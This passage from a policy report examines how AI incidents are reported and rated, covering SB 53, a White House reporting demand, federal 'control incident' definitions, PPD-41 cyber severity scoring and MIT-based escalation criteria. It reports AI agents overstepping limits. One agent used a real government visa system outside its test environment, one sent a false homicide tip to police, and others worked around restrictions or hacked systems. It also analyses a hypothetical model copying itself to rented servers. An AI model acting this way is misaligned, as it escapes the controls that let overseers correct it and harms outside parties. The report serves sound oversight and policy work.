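Other companies have also been slow to disclose incidents after detecting them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

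#### Would SB 53 have required a report?

SB 53 would almost certainly not have required Anthropic to report either case. Nobody stole or altered any weights, nobody was hurt, and no harm approached the catastrophic-risk thresholds. The fake tip was aimed at the police, and the Act covers only deception against the developer. It is also unclear whether Haiku 4.5 passes the training threshold for a frontier model. If the Act had applied, a report one to two and a half weeks after detection would have been close to California's 15-day limit and well outside the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow.

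The visa case shows that an event can matter to a government even if it does little damage. An agent that could not complete its task in the practice environment used a real government system, and nobody noticed for months. The same behaviour on a payments system or an industrial control panel could be far more dangerous. According to Fortune, Anthropic described most of the behaviours it disclosed as "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it should stop. The company said it was changing its training to reduce this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported in early December that the company had also revised how it evaluates models.

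### The White House demand

The visa applications prompted the first federal demand for incident reports. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then remedy the harm. It called this process a "critical national security obligation" and "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

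The statement leaves out most of what a company's lawyers would need from a reporting rule. It does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or name an office to contact. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, and Curi and colleagues both pointed out that it also sets no penalty. Its only threat is that the government will not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate correction.

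The legal basis is also weak. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding between the president and the leading AI companies. Fischer and Presta list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes that accord as nonbinding. A developer that never signed it would have even less reason to feel bound by it.

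Even so, a company with federal contracts, or one hoping for official goodwill, may find it unwise to ignore the White House. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the move a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. The move also goes further than state law on public disclosure. SB 53 keeps reports confidential, whereas the task force told Anthropic that it expected full transparency to the public and the affected organisations.

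The White House demand would cover the hospital case, since the faulty update is plainly an incident involving a company's model. This makes it the broadest reporting duty in the United States, though it has the weakest legal basis.

A few days later, at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. No procedure had been written when the demand was made.

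### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which supplies some of the missing definitions. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. The last three concern reporting: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly".

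The guidance centers on control incidents, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether these define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page, the guidance counts its actions as instructed and treats the hacker's attack as the main cause.

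The incident need not affect any outsider, and it can happen during development or evaluation, before release, a period the EU's rules arguably exempt. The agencies also separate control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cyber incidents, which target a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face break-in was. A control incident can also fall outside computer security, for instance when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it was told to leave alone.

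A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent tried to send data out of its test environment and a firewall blocked it, that would probably be a control near miss. Because a control incident may itself be harmless, a near miss can be two steps away from any damage. SB 53 would require a report of a near miss only in the rare case where it also met the test for deception.

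Anthropic's visa case fits the new definition well, because the agent left the practice environment that defined its task. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. The agent was told to perform tasks on real web pages, so an engineer could say it followed instructions. But the definition includes implicit policies, and few operators would intend their agent to send false information to murder investigators. It is also debatable whether submitting a form that a spam filter caught was a "significant" action.

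The hospital fault would not be a control incident, because the model misread dates but did not exceed any limits set for it. A government that relied only on the key practices would learn that an agent had disobeyed instructions in a laboratory before it learned that sixty hospitals were working on paper.

The agencies have not yet produced a severity score for control incidents and advise each company to set its own criteria and scoring in the meantime. Two companies could therefore give the same event different ratings before either reported it to the federal government.

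### Candour and liability

American companies, like European ones, have reason to fear that a regulator will use a detailed report against them, and Hoefer notes that plaintiffs and prosecutors could too. A lawyer might reasonably advise a company to write as little as possible.

In mid-November the administration apparently tried to reduce this problem. According to an administration official cited by Emergent, a software company that runs a news page, the task force advised federal agencies to limit, for the next 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. Officials reportedly told the agencies that older standards for regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. The account should be treated with some caution because it places the meeting on a Thursday but dates it 14 November, which was a Saturday.

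If the account is right, the protection is limited. The task force gave advice, so each agency would still decide whether to follow it. Restraint by federal regulators also would not stop private lawsuits or action by a state attorney general. Emergent describes the protected reports as voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the October statement that reporting was "not optional". According to the same account, Michael was still working with companies on standard reporting procedures at that point.

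### How federal guidance could become binding

State laws could give federal guidance legal force. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law, even if the federal document is voluntary.

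New York has a similar clause, but developers that use it must send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time. Illinois is stricter and will accept a federal substitute only if the federal rules also require independent audits of the company's catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, so purely voluntary practices would not qualify.

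## How the United States rates a cyber incident and starts a national response

Cyber incidents, unlike control incidents, have had a federal severity scale and a procedure for starting a national response since July 2016, when President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). The directive is the closest thing the government has to a template for AI incidents.

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) instructs federal agencies, mainly to settle in advance who leads when several of them have to act at once. It places no duties on companies and gives no agency new powers.

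### What makes a cyber incident significant

The directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or conducted through a computer network that actually or imminently endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, the infrastructure they control or the information they hold. An incident need not involve an attacker, since the directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as threats to digital infrastructure. A vulnerability that nobody has exploited may also count.

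Agencies handle most cyber incidents through their ordinary procedures. The directive reserves its special arrangements for a *significant* cyber incident, which is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to the country's national security, foreign relations or economy, or to the American public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. Because the harm need only be likely, officials can act before it occurs. The directive sets no minimum for deaths, financial losses or people affected.

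A "group of related cyber incidents" can also meet this test together. For example, intruders might steal maintenance records from eighty small water companies. No single theft would matter much nationally, but a foreign government with all eighty sets of records could use them to plan a wider attack. The directive does not define "related", although a shared attacker or software flaw would be the obvious reason to group incidents.

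### The six severity levels

The White House released a severity scale with the directive to give all agencies the same view of how bad an incident is, how urgent the response should be and whether senior officials need to be involved. The accompanying fact sheet, *Presidential Policy Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), describes six levels. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the same wording in its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. The middle levels refer to six interests: public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence.

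| Level | Name and colour | How likely is harm? | What harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency, black | Imminent threat | Loss of critical services on a wide scale, an unstable national government, or American deaths |
| 4 | Severe, red | Likely | Significant impact on any of the interests except public confidence |
| 3 | High, orange | Likely | Demonstrable impact on any of the six interests |
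| 2 | Medium, yellow | Possible | Any impact on the six interests |
| 1 | Low, green | Unlikely | Any impact on the six interests |
| 0 | Baseline, white | Very unlikely | None of consequence, or the event is unconfirmed |

CISA divides the lowest level in two, with blue for minor events and white for negligible ones.

From Level 0 to Level 3, the scale mainly measures likelihood. Level 4 differs from Level 3 in the size of the harm, and Level 5 adds imminence. Read literally, this puts a small chance of a catastrophe at Level 2, the same level as a small chance of minor harm. Public confidence is also no longer a criterion above Level 3. If someone hijacked the emergency alert system and people stopped believing its warnings, the incident could not rise above Level 3 unless it also threatened something else, such as safety.

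The scale's vague wording drew criticism. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, faulted the government for giving no standard way to place an incident on the scale and for not separating different types of incident. In its data on 2,030 cyber events, stealing or exploiting information was still more common than disrupting operations. The two kinds of event can be hard to compare, because a theft may cause no visible harm for years.

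### How CISA turns an incident into a number

CISA has a partial answer to the first criticism, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. It rates eight factors and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, a report on the countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, explains the arithmetic. Each factor has a weight, and each possible answer earns a number of points. The score is a weighted average:

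score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (w₈ × p₈)

Here *p* is the points for a factor, *w* is its weight, and the eight weights add up to 1.

Outsiders cannot reproduce CISA's ratings. US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team that became part of CISA, put a working version of the calculator online, but this *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* carries a warning that its settings are notional and differ from the internal ones. The following example therefore uses made-up points, weights and cut-offs.

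Suppose hackers working for a foreign government break into the company that makes the hospital scheduling software and scramble the software's dates, and sixty hospitals switch to paper.

| Factor | Answer in this case | Points | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact: the effect on services | A critical service is unavailable | 100 | 0.20 | 20.0 |
| Observed activity: how far the attack has progressed | It has taken effect | 100 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
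| Location: where in the network the activity appeared | Business network, level 2 of 7 | 30 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| Actor: who is responsible | A foreign state | 100 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| Information impact: what data the victim lost | Passwords to core systems | 85 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| Recoverability: the time and resources needed | Unpredictable, with outside help needed | 70 | 0.10 | 7.0 |
| Cross-sector dependency: how far other sectors rely on this one | Moderate | 60 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
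| Potential impact: the national effect if the victim's services failed completely | Fairly high | 70 | 0.15 | 10.5 |
| **Total** | | | **1.00** | **76.5** |

If Low starts at 30, Medium at 50, High at 70 and Severe at 85, the attack rates High, which is Level 3 and counts as significant. But if CISA does not yet know who the hackers are, and an unknown attacker adds no points, the score falls to 66.5 and the attack drops to Level 2, although the harm to the hospitals is the same. The White House acknowledged in its fact sheet that responders may not know the perpetrator in the early stages.

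The organisation that reports an incident supplies only some of the information used to rate it. CISA's analysts assess the actor, the cross-sector dependency and the potential impact, because a single victim would rarely know them.

A civilian federal agency must notify CISA within one hour after its main security or IT team identifies a possible compromise, using best estimates where facts are missing. CISA then has an hour to send back a risk rating, so a first rating can exist two hours after the agency identifies the problem. By comparison, California gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident. Reporting under the federal guidelines is voluntary for companies.

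Scoring works less well for groups of related incidents. According to *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system relies on expert judgment rather than set criteria when such incidents happen at the same time, which can make ratings inconsistent. In the example of the eighty water companies, the calculator might give each theft a low score, and an analyst would have to notice the connection and decide how much weight to give it.

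### What Level 3 sets off

Under the fact sheet, an incident at Level 3 or above triggers the directive's coordination arrangements. These operate at three levels:

- In the White House, the **Cyber Response Group** coordinates policy. It brings together senior officials from the main security, law enforcement, intelligence and economic departments, and passes questions that it cannot settle to more senior committees of the National Security Council.
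- Nationally, a **Cyber Unified Coordination Group** (UCG) coordinates the response among agencies and, where useful, with companies, state governments and foreign partners. Agencies that lack the capacity to cope also activate surge procedures, which provide dedicated leaders, staff and facilities.
- On the ground, the lead agencies coordinate with each other and with the victim, and may work from the victim's premises.

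The Cyber Response Group meets regularly whether or not there is an emergency. A UCG exists only for a particular incident, and the directive provides five routes to forming one:

1. The Principals Committee of the National Security Council, made up of cabinet-level officials, orders it.
2. The Deputies Committee, made up of their deputies, orders it.
3. The Cyber Response Group orders it.
4. Two or more agencies that usually take part in the Cyber Response Group request it.
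5. A significant cyber incident affects a company on a list that the Secretary of Homeland Security keeps. The list covers critical infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects.

Only the last route depends on the facts of the incident rather than on someone's decision. The fact sheet suggests that every Level 3 incident leads to a UCG, but under the directive's text someone must normally order or request one. Under the fourth route, two agencies can start a UCG without first persuading the White House.

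Inside the group, the work divides into three lines of effort, each with a lead agency:

- **Threat response** means investigating the crime, gathering evidence, identifying the attacker and disrupting further attacks. The Justice Department leads, acting through the FBI and a joint investigative task force.
- **Asset response** means helping victims to protect and repair their systems, and finding others who are exposed to the same weakness. The Department of Homeland Security leads, now mainly through CISA.
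- **Intelligence support** means building a picture of the threat and finding gaps in what the government knows. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads.

A fourth line of effort, keeping the victim's business running, is the victim's responsibility. The government typically stays out of it when the victim is a private company. In the hospital attack, the FBI would pursue the hackers and CISA would help clean the software firm's servers, but the hospitals would have to rebook the patients. The Department of Health and Human Services would join the group because it is responsible for the health sector.

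Each agency in a UCG keeps its own legal authority and control of its own staff and equipment. The 2016 *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, which turns the directive into more detailed procedures, lists the existing laws that agencies can rely on, including the Communications Act of 1934 and the Defense Production Act. Under the White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, a UCG dissolves when agencies no longer need enhanced coordination or when one agency can manage what remains, and a review of its work must reach the Cyber Response Group within 30 days.

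### The groups formed so far

The three best-known groups all responded to hacking campaigns that officials linked to foreign states.

In the SolarWinds case, hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network-management software. The security company FireEye exposed the campaign on 13 December 2020, and three days later the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a Unified Coordination Group (UCG). By then, customers had been installing the corrupted updates since March.

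Microsoft disclosed attacks on its Exchange email servers on 2 March 2021. By mid-March, the White House had a Unified Coordination Group (UCG) working on the response, with private companies involved. In April, the government wound down the surge efforts of both this group and the SolarWinds UCG.

The third case was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American telephone networks. News reports of it appeared in late September 2024, and the White House formed a UCG around two weeks later. Officials have since said they had known about the campaign since about early summer, several months before the UCG was formed.

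Officials formed each group soon after the public learned of the campaign, but much longer after the intrusion itself. The government does not need visible damage to form a group. All three campaigns began mainly as espionage, and none had shut down a critical service when the government formed its group.

The procedures behind these groups are overdue for revision. CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) set the end of 2024 as the target for approving and publishing an updated response plan. By then CISA had released only a pre-decisional draft, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024). Comments closed on 14 February 2025. CISA has apparently not adopted the update, and Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still describes the 2016 plan as the existing framework.

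### Two other federal labels

American officials use two other labels that sound like "significant cyber incident" but have different consequences.

"Major incident" is a category under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which governs the security of federal agencies' systems. The White House budget office defines the term, and its guidance has long included a breach of personal data that affects 100,000 people or more. The affected agency decides whether an incident qualifies, although CISA will suggest the label if it rates the incident High. The agency must report a major incident to Congress within seven days of identifying it. Every major incident automatically counts as significant under PPD-41.

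The Secretary of Homeland Security can also formally declare a "significant incident" under the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, which Congress passed in 2021 as part of an infrastructure law. The declaration opens a fund that can pay for technical help to public and private victims. Congress provided $100 million for the fund over five years. The Secretary must make the decision personally, after consulting the National Cyber Director. No Secretary is publicly known to have used the power in its first three years.

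| | Significant cyber incident | Major incident | Declared significant incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose systems? | Anyone's | Federal agencies' | Anyone's, except national security and some defence and intelligence systems |
| What is the test? | Likely and demonstrable national harm | The budget office's criteria | The same kind of harm, and other resources are likely to be insufficient |
| What follows? | Coordination under PPD-41 | A report to Congress, and coordination under PPD-41 | Money from the response fund |
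| How long does it last? | Until one agency can manage alone | No fixed period | Up to 120 days, renewable |

The declaration depends on the responders' capacity as well as the damage. A severe attack would not qualify if CISA could handle it within its normal budget, but a smaller one might if CISA's teams were already fully occupied.

### How much of this would work for AI

Some AI incidents already fall under the existing directive, such as the Hugging Face break-in and the hacking campaign that used Claude Code. Officials could rate both and form a UCG.

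A faulty model is harder to classify. The hospital malfunction could count as a cyber incident under PPD-41, because the wrong dates damage the integrity of the booking data and the directive mentions malfunctions. It may not meet FISMA's narrower definition, which requires either that someone acted "without lawful authority" or that the event violated, or imminently threatened to violate, the law or security rules. The faulty update came from the legitimate supplier in the normal way.

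A separate directive for AI could keep the test for significance almost unchanged, because the test's list of national harms does not mention computers. On Monday morning, with sixty hospitals working on paper and dialysis patients missing treatment, officials could reasonably conclude that demonstrable harm to public health was likely. They could act before anyone was hurt, when neither the EU's Article 73 nor California's SB 53 would require a report.

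Grouping related incidents would carry over to AI too, and might be easier. Investigators can take months to show that the same hackers were behind several intrusions, but the hospitals' records would show which version of the model each was using.

The president could also set up an AI coordination group by directive, without waiting for Congress, because the group would rely on powers that agencies already have. Those powers might be inadequate, however, if a foreign developer refused to withdraw the faulty update.

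The scoring system is much less suitable. The same invented weights show why:

| Factor | Foreign hackers scramble the dates | A faulty model misreads the dates | A model copies itself to rented servers and has done nothing else yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Observed activity | 10.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Location | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Actor | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information impact | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
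| Recoverability | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Cross-sector dependency | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Potential impact | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| **Score** | **76.5** | **48.0** | **20.0** |
| **Level** | **3, High** | **1, Low** | **0, Baseline** |

The faulty model disrupts the hospitals as much as the hackers do, but it scores 28.5 points less because there is no attack to observe, no attacker to identify and no stolen data. The size of the gap depends on the made-up weights, but any weights would produce some gap if a malfunction earns no points on those three factors. With these weights, such a malfunction would score only 70, the bottom of the High band, even if it earned full marks on the other five factors.

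The escaped model scores lowest, although it may be the most dangerous of the three. CISA's "potential impact" factor estimates what the country would lose if the victim's services stopped, and here the victim is a small company that rents out servers. None of the eight factors covers what the model can do, how many copies are running or whether anyone can shut them down.

Officials could correct a low score. A White House committee can order a UCG whatever the score, and the severity scale would let officials place the escaped model at Level 2 or above if they thought harm was possible. But a standard score is meant to reduce argument, and with these factors, officials who wanted to escalate would have to dispute their own score.

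Other countries rate incidents in ways that would be easier to adapt. Canada's "injury test", which CSIS describes, sorts incidents into four levels by the severity and scope of harm to areas such as public health, finances, government services and national security. The rating does not depend on who caused the harm or where in a network it began, so a disruption would be rated the same whether the faulty model or the hackers caused it. The test would still underrate the escaped model, which has not injured anyone.

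The division of labour would also need to change. In the hospital malfunction, there is no intruder to pursue, so the most urgent job would be to find every customer using the faulty model and restore the old version, which only the developer can do quickly. Finding others at risk is part of asset response, but none of the three lead agencies specialises in how AI models behave. The directive also doesn't list AI as a critical infrastructure sector. A developer would most naturally fall under information technology, which is the responsibility of the Department of Homeland Security.

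The Super Intelligence Force also has a competing claim to lead. The Director of National Intelligence heads it, but PPD-41 gives the director's office only the supporting intelligence role. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the directive would put the FBI and CISA in charge of the main response, while the company that built the agent would have instructions to report to the White House.

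## Scales made for AI incidents

CISA's scoring system underrates incidents caused by a faulty model because many of its points depend on there being an attacker. Researchers who design scales for AI start from the harm, whoever or whatever caused it. The most detailed published scale comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where researchers use it to rate past incidents. Gomez and colleagues used MIT's harm categories in a procedure for deciding when an AI event needs an international response, and tested it on ten real events.

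### The MIT scale

The scale grew out of ratings for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, initially gave each incident a single overall rating. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* defined an incident as "severe" if a small number of people died or suffered grave injuries, or if it significantly disrupted finances, politics or civil liberties across a region or country. Harm that nearly happened also counted, so an accident that almost killed many people would get the top rating, "critical".

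CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* gave researchers a more careful way to identify harms but left severity to future versions. Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) added a severity scale with five levels and measurable criteria for ten categories of harm based on CSET's taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which grew out of that work, has since added three more categories: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

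MIT FutureTech, a research group, published the criteria for the original ten categories when it surveyed experts on how much harm AI might do between 2025 and 2030. The numbers are mostly in these categories:

| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Property damage or direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | At most brief local disruption | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
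| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Moderate to significant local disruption | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Widespread regional disruption, up to failure of a critical service | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Regional to national collapse | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
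| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Continental to global collapse | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The other five categories are environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment (discrimination), human and civil rights, and democratic norms. Their criteria are mostly described in words rather than numbers. For example, Level 4 for democratic norms is a breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover.

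The levels are very wide. Level 3 covers both one death and 99 deaths, and Level 4 covers both 100 deaths and 900,000. The money column also has no level for damage between $10 billion and $100 billion, so it would leave out NotPetya, which is usually estimated to have done a little more than $10 billion of damage.

Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing in every category. California's law defines catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, but on the MIT scale 60 deaths are Level 3 and $1 billion of damage is Level 4. A government that activated its crisis arrangements at Level 4 would therefore activate them for the property damage but not for the 60 deaths.

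This scale handles the hospital malfunction better than the cyber score did. Sixty hospitals working from paper would probably count as a widespread regional disruption, Level 3 for infrastructure, and the rating would be the same if hackers had scrambled the dates. The model that has copied itself to rented servers would still get a 1 in every category, because it has not harmed anyone yet.

### Who does the rating

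A large language model rates the incidents in the MIT tracker. In the version that Mylius described, the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify incidents. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents, and that this happened more often in the verbal categories than in the numerical ones.

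The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. Another of its pages, *How is AI harming us?*, describes the spot checks and says nobody has completed a systematic validation study.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data on 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. Ten of them were rated 5 for direct financial harm, which by the survey's criteria would mean that AI had caused ten separate losses of $100 billion or more. That looks wrong, so either the tracker uses lower limits than the survey did, or the model overrates some losses.

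Errors like these matter more to an official rating one incident than to researchers looking for patterns across 1,600, because a single point can separate Level 3 from Level 4.

### Eight criteria for an international response

The first version of a paper by Gomez and colleagues compared AI rules with those of other fields and proposed criteria for escalating an AI incident internationally. The second version, retitled *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), focused on how those criteria performed.

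The team started with 27 candidate criteria and kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere, and could be judged with the information available early on. It dropped the attacker's intent, which earns points in CISA's score, because responders can rarely establish it at the start. The World Health Organization's rules similarly apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

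An assessor works through the eight that remain in order:

1. **AI causation.** Was AI a cause of the event, and how confident is the assessor of that?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude the event, as they often do for military uses? The team adds no exclusions of its own.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough before anyone has confirmed harm.
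4. **Pattern.** Does the event share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor rates them together.
5. **Harm.** Which of MIT's harm categories does the event fall into, and has the harm reached Level 4 or 5?
6. **Spread across borders.** Do countries need to coordinate to contain the event?
7. **Irreversible harm across borders.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others? The assessor considers in turn whether responders can contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state.
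8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted event reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, usually because of an immediate trigger or Level 4 harm that also spreads across borders. "Alert" means countries should share information or offer help, because the event has revealed a wider weakness or matters abroad without being severe enough to escalate. "Discard" means no international response is needed.

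A discarded event can still be a national emergency. If all sixty hospitals were in one country and the fault had appeared nowhere else, an assessor would discard the case, even if the health ministry had already opened its crisis cell. If pharmacies abroad were using the same model, the result would probably be an alert.

### Ten incidents

| Event | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked hackers used Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | An immediate trigger |
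| Users of Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, created sexualised images of people without their consent, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severity, once the team rated the images together |
| Researchers opened an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severity, once the team rated the cases together |
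| An AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Fell short of the tests for escalation |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not among the causes |
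| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns of AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |
| A pro-Russian network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to identify, such as the hacking campaign. They also picked out the Moltbook exposure, which did little damage (Level 2 or 3) but could have reached Level 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

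The ricin case shows a weakness in the order of the criteria. Help with a chemical or biological weapon is supposed to trigger escalation at once, but the assessor considers it only after confirming that AI was involved. Nobody had confirmed AI's role in this case, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so discarding the case may have been right. In a live emergency, though, confirmation could take weeks. A government that copied this list would do better to let assessors consider the weapons criterion once there is a credible suspicion of AI involvement.

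The test used only ten cases, and the team that chose them also designed the criteria and did the rating. The team acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently, and recommends exercises with outside participants. There were also no agreed right answers to compare the outcomes with. Because all ten events were prominent or alarming, the test cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would raise among the hundreds of minor incidents in a typical year. The test is therefore more useful for finding where such criteria fail than for showing that they work.

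### Why a trigger needs definitions and data

Gomez and colleagues' main explanation for the difficult cases is that an escalation trigger, however well worded, will not fire unless someone holds data that would reveal the event and there are definitions for turning that data into a category and a level.

The EU AI Act's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" is an example. The team objects that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious". The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 suggests one, a hospital admission, but the company that makes a chatbot does not see hospital admissions.

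EU financial rules, by contrast, give banks numerical thresholds that they can check against their own records. These include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in two or more member states, and a cost above €100,000.

Sometimes no company has the data. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and even a complete exchange of data between AI developers would have missed them. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest working out in advance who could observe each stage of each type of incident. They would also replace legal tests that are too vague to apply under pressure with measurable ones.

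### When four 3s do not make a 4

The Grok images and the psychological harm to ChatGPT users revealed a different gap. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but neither met the numerical criteria for Level 4 in any category, partly because distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity did not fit the descriptions. The procedure also had no rule for combining categories. The team still escalated both events because it judged the harm to be severe when it considered all the cases together. This was reasonable, but another assessor who kept to the written criteria would have stopped at Level 3.

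Incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories are fairly common. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the number of such incidents reported almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

Rating three invented events makes the problem clearer. In the first, the hospital failure lasts a week. Five patients die, a region loses its dialysis service, the hospitals lose $40 million, and a hurried repair exposes the records of 200,000 patients. In the second, a fault in trading software costs an investment firm $150 million and does no other harm. In the third, software that calculates drug doses kills 300 people before anyone notices.

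| | Hospital failure | Trading fault | Dosing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Financial loss | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Privacy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other six categories | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Highest rating** | **3** | **4** | **4** |
| **Sum of all ten ratings** | **18** | **13** | **13** |
| **Count rule: three or more 3s make a 4** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
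| **Lookup table (described below)** | **4** | **3** | **4** |

#### Taking the highest rating

MIT FutureTech told its experts that if an event could cause several types of harm, they should rate it at the highest level among them. This rule is easy to apply, and it prevents low ratings in other categories from hiding a serious harm in one. But it rates the trading fault above the hospital failure, which killed five people. An event rated 3 in all ten categories would also get the same overall rating as an event rated 3 in only one.

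#### Adding or averaging

Adding the ratings moves the hospital failure to the top, five points above the dosing error, which killed sixty times as many people. The dosing error's average rating is 1.3, close to "negligible".

More fundamentally, the levels are ranks. They put events in order but do not measure the distance between them, so any labels that keep the order are equally valid. If we number the levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the hospital failure adds up to 406 and the trading fault to 1,009, so the trading fault becomes the worse event. The ordinary labels are no more natural than these, since the limits for financial loss rise a hundredfold from one level to the next.

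CISA's cyber score is also a sum, but it adds points instead of ranks. CISA deliberately chose how many points each answer is worth, and so how far apart the answers are, though it may have chosen poorly.

Giudici and colleagues avoid the mistake of treating severity levels as quantities by counting how many incidents fall at each level. Their main index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the levels. They warn that a high value does not mean greater severity, though they suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination. Environmental harm ranks first of the ten categories, at 0.4612, because almost every incident has the same low rating for it. By their formula, the index would be 0.4619 if every incident had exactly the same rating. Malicious content ranks last on this index but first on their measure of how far direct harm leans towards the higher levels.

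#### Counting the 3s

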